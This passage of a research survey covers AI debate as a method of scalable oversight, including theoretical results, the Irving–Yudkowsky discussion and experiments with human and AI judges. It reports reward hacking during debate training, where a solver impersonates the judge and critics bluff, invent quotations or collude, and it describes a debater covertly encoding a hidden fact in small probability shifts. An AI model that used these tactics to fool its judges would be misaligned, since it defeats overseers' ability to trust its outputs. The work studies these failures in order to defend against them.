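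A few mistakes by the judge can lead to many wrong answers. Lechner and colleagues describe problems in which debaters make at most *m* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least some constant multiple of *m* × *k* if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. If *m* is 20, five bad verdicts could lead to something like 100 wrong answers. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the best methods make only about one extra mistake per wrong label in the long run.

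Lechner and colleagues also expect the advantage of advanced AI to come mostly from facts and patterns that people have not learned, rather than from extraordinary computing power. That would make the learning process more important than the PSPACE result suggests.

### True statements chosen to steer the judge

A debater may influence the judge's other beliefs even if every statement is true and the verdict is right. Suppose a city is deciding whether to buy a bus. Alice could support the purchase with accurate safety figures that also make the local railway look dangerous, because she wants the city to cut the railway's funding later. Bob has no reason to put the railway's record in context if that would not change the verdict on the bus.

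Holland and colleagues study this freedom in the protocol where Alice writes out the whole argument. They give her a hidden yes-or-no fact unrelated to the question. She raises her probability estimates slightly if the fact is true and lowers them slightly if it is false. With *K* = 1, the judge rules against her only if an estimate is off by at least 1/600, so a shift of 0.001 would normally survive a challenge. The information she reveals grows with the square of the shift and in proportion to the number of rounds. A long debate can therefore reveal a good deal about the hidden fact without changing Alice's chance of winning.

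The calculation measures how much information the debate contains about the hidden fact, but does not show that a human judge would notice that information or change her mind. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have Bob look for small errors that persist in one direction over many rounds. This gives the judge more work and does not in general restrict which true arguments Alice can choose.

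### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026, Irving discussed these methods for 90 minutes at a conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The forum user gustaf published a record of the discussion, *Transcript* (2026). The two speakers began by holding a hand high or low to show how strongly they disagreed with each other's statements. Yudkowsky said he expected "superalignment", the task of making AI safe when it is far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

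Proofs about debate can't settle this disagreement, because Yudkowsky doubts the people and organisations that would have to do the work. A developer would still have to adopt a sound protocol, pay for the human judgments and notice if training went wrong. Irving is optimistic only by comparison. He told 80,000 Hours that no method now in use definitely works for systems much more capable than people, and that methods that do work may be slower and more expensive. He thinks companies racing each other would find it hard to accept the delay and expense without some pressure from governments.

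He also warned against relying too much on experiments with current models. In June 2026 he said that models managed only a couple of rounds of adversarial argument before their accuracy collapsed, whereas people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points.

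## Debate between AI systems: the experiments

Most experiments on debate have tested whether a weaker judge decides better after hearing two AI systems argue. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Fewer have trained AI systems by rewarding the winner, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018.

### Debates about a hidden text

The earliest results came from two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and others, in which people argued about reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and others found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

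Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found large gains with AI debaters. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Debaters could therefore leave passages out but could not get away with inventing them. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from the two.

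| | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. Consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and nobody contradicted them. In debates, greater persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than it helped the other side. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge can trust the quotations.

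Debaters who have read a text hidden from the judge can help her just by showing her parts of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore included mathematics, coding and logic problems in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a hidden text, but otherwise it made little or no difference compared with the judge answering alone.

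Consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant again had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its answer, judges were just as convinced when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. They also ran debates in which one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Compared with consultancy, judges in these debates did slightly worse when the chosen answer was right but much better when it was wrong. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts would reinforce fewer of its mistakes with debate than with consultancy.

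### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps a judge that can see the whole problem. A model called the proposer solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its solution. A critic, running on the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. No model had to argue for an answer it considered wrong, which made consultancy a fairer comparison than in the earlier studies.

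The study scores judges by "macro-F1", which penalises a judge who gives the same verdict every time. For correct solutions, the F1 score is

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FP* is the number of wrong ones it accepts and *FN* is the number of correct ones it rejects. The score for wrong solutions works the same way, with accepting and rejecting swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 80 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 80% of the time. But it scores 0.89 on the correct solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

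Debate raised macro-F1 in three of the five pairs of models and had no significant effect in the other two:

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checks the claims, in consultancy and in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
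| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, it did better in consultancy, so the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. They treat this as the more reliable figure.

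Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs where debate failed, the two models were about equally good at this. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at producing them, since that was true in all five pairs.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. The last column of the table shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. Where debate helped, they nearly always had. In the other two pairs, judges did this less often once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. In every pair, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. Five pairs are also too few to rule out a simpler explanation, such as the general ability of the models. In a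 June 2026 update that added mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that debate helps once the judge is above a certain level of ability.

Debate helped mainly by leading judges to reject wrong solutions. In the three pairs where it helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, with little change in how often they rejected correct ones. A single critique was enough, since judges in these pairs gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases when Elasky and colleagues left out the later exchanges. On the programming problems, judges still did worse than with debate when a second consultant replaced the critic, so the benefit did not come just from more computing or more argument.

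Judges who benefited from debate scored within 3 points of the critic, so they had in effect adopted the critic's judgment. This is good if the critic's goal is to be right, as it was here. The result is weaker evidence about a critic whose goal is to mislead the judge, or one that misses the same errors as the proposer. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions, as one would expect from a model checking its own work.

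### People and AI models as judges

The AI judges in these experiments stand in for people, but people may respond to debate differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both on the same material. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. One pair was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements over three rounds. Judges said which statement they believed before and after the debate.

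The 507 human judgments came from people recruited online, each taking part in only one condition. In one condition, participants answered a related question after the debate instead of the original one, to test whether they had learned something more general. In another, they then discussed the debate in groups.

| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
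| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussing it in a group | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. That group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing. If some people were guessing, asking them again would have moved the group closer to 50% even without a debate. This effect can't explain the 11 points that the group that later held discussions gained from reading the debate, because that group started at 52%. The results suggest that debate helped people, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

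People's confidence after the debate helped predict whether they were right. In the first and third rows, 74% of answers given with at least 75% confidence were correct, compared with 61% of all answers. An overseer could therefore act on confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, though only about a quarter of verdicts would meet a threshold of 85%.

Results for AI judges varied by model:

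| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for the small model Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with consultancy, which lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

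Most of the AI judges already knew the facts from their training, so debate could do little except lead them away from correct answers. Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison with people fairer by instructing AI judges to start from either a true or a false view of each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%. But the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges that started with the false view fell from 13% to 8%. The judges were told to answer from the assigned view but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

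The contrast between people and AI models is less clear than the paper's title suggests, because the people did not know the answers, while the AI models either knew them or were pretending not to. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't assume a format that helps human judges will also help the AI models that replace them.

### Juries of several judges

A jury can correct one judge's mistakes if its members make different ones. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 65% of the time. With seven people, it is right 71% of the time.

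Carro and colleagues combined human judgments into group votes. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, as people were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Juries of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not work as well. Voting did not significantly improve their accuracy, and seven judges were not significantly better than three. This is unsurprising, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring three judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Most of the drop came from juries in which two judges started with the true view and one with the false view. The accuracy of these juries fell from 93% to 82%.

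In juries made up of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. Those who had the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In juries that mixed five models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. But the judges in mixed juries had also been given different personal backgrounds to play, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.

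### Training by debate

These experiments all tested models that had not been trained to win debates. Training makes the judge's task harder because a model can try thousands of ways to persuade the judge and will repeat whatever works. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters on questions about texts hidden from the judge made judges more accurate. Half of the debaters in that study had to defend a wrong answer.

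Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model to solve mathematics problems. One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, saw it and wrote a critique. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, then judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. In a second version, used for comparison, Alice trained without Bob. A third version rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. In the first two, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

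| Reward during training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on Alice alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| Whether the answer is correct | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the correct answers. The gain was only 2 points, from four training runs with debate and three without. What happened after accuracy peaked matters more, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, which is a sign of reward hacking, whereas with Bob her accuracy levelled off and stayed high.

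Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)],

where *TN* is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are correct, and that the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. Its score is 0.58. If Alice learns to win the judge over, it might accept 74 correct answers and 22 wrong ones. Her reward rises from 80% to 96%, but the judge's score drops to 0.24. In the experiment, the score fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

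Without an opponent, Alice learned to write comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

Debate training was slower and more complicated. It needed a lower learning rate to stay stable, and only half of each training batch improved Alice's solutions. But two simpler remedies did worse than training Alice alone. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster when the judge compared two solutions, and making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

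### Critics who exploit the judge

Bob also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long answers. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their blog post about the study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. The limit also prevents Bob from explaining a subtle error at length.

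Even with the limit, Bob quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. He did so even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, because confirming them earned him no reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not too worried if Bob lies, since the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as he can whatever the facts. They worry more that the limit may also block good criticisms.

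Wells and others (2026) had also trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. As Kenton and colleagues describe the results, Alice's counterpart became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the exploitation of the judge got worse. The two experiments differed in several ways:

- Wells and others used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why they limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems in the later study left more room to learn without such a limit.
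- Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and adjusted all of the model's parameters during training.
- They also kept critiques very short.

The short critiques may be the most important difference, because Bob exploited the judge too when he could write as much as he liked. But nobody has varied these features one at a time. Both studies found that critics exploit a weak judge unless something stops them, so they agree more than their headline results suggest.

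Solutions can improve while the judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and a blustering critic cuts these figures to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but they are still 30 percentage points more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, compared with 40 before. The solver can still learn from that difference, but it disappears if the critic wins every time.

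Letting Alice reply is one way to restrain a critic, but Kenton and colleagues found that it made no difference with their usual judge. When they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanations to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply then made the judge more reliable, and her accuracy was nearly as high as with the stronger judge. This may explain why replies did not help in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, whose critics had not been trained to win and so made fewer false claims for the proposer to answer.

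It is less clear whether the critic needs training at all. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further benefit. However, Kenton and colleagues found in early experiments that a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

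The two results may be compatible. Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, whereas training can lead it to new tricks, such as impersonating the judge. A critic that is never trained may fail to counter them. The Arcadia Alignment experiment also used only 28 questions in its main tests, too few to detect a small benefit.

### Tasks without known answers

Debate would be most useful for work that nobody can easily grade, such as research plans or long reports. Researchers test it on mathematics and programming because they can compare the judge's verdicts with the truth. A method that fails on these tasks is unlikely to succeed on harder ones, so the experiments are useful for finding faults. In some of them, for example, critics won by writing at length, and some judges stopped checking once a critic had spoken.

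Success on these tasks is weaker evidence that debate will work on questions without objective answers. A judge can often test a claim about a calculation by redoing it, but can't do the same for a claim that a research plan is promising. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones when there is no objective answer. They also found signs that tricks for persuading a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A model might therefore learn such a trick on a few badly judged tasks and use it on many others.

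Researchers also use known answers to get debate working. Without them, a developer could notice that Bob was winning almost every debate, but not that the judge was slowly becoming less reliable. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge, which requires at least some problems with known answers. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models with a weak judge and using a much stronger model, which takes no part in the training, to estimate whether the work is improving. Researchers would still miss any error that the stronger model shares with the small models and the judge.

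### Debaters with a shared aim

None of these experiments tests debaters that have developed a shared aim against the judge. Kenton and colleagues came closest when they instructed both debaters to mislead a weakened judge. Alice was told to give a wrong answer, and Bob was told to bring the judge to the wrong verdict, which meant supporting Alice whenever she was wrong. But their rewards remained opposed, and during training Alice began to ignore her instructions and solve the problems. She reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debates, although Bob kept inventing errors and the judge was less reliable.

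This shows that training can override an instruction to deceive, but not that having an opponent causes this. Alice learned to ignore the instruction even when she trained without Bob, because correct answers won the judge's approval more easily. An instruction is also a weak substitute for an aim that a model has learned and might protect. Brown, Kirch and colleagues also told debaters to lie and collude on some topics while keeping their rewards opposed, and found that accuracy recovered more slowly on those topics.

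Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and that models that are already misaligned "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". They intend to begin debate training before a model becomes misaligned. A developer following this plan would need some other way to establish that the model was not already misaligned.
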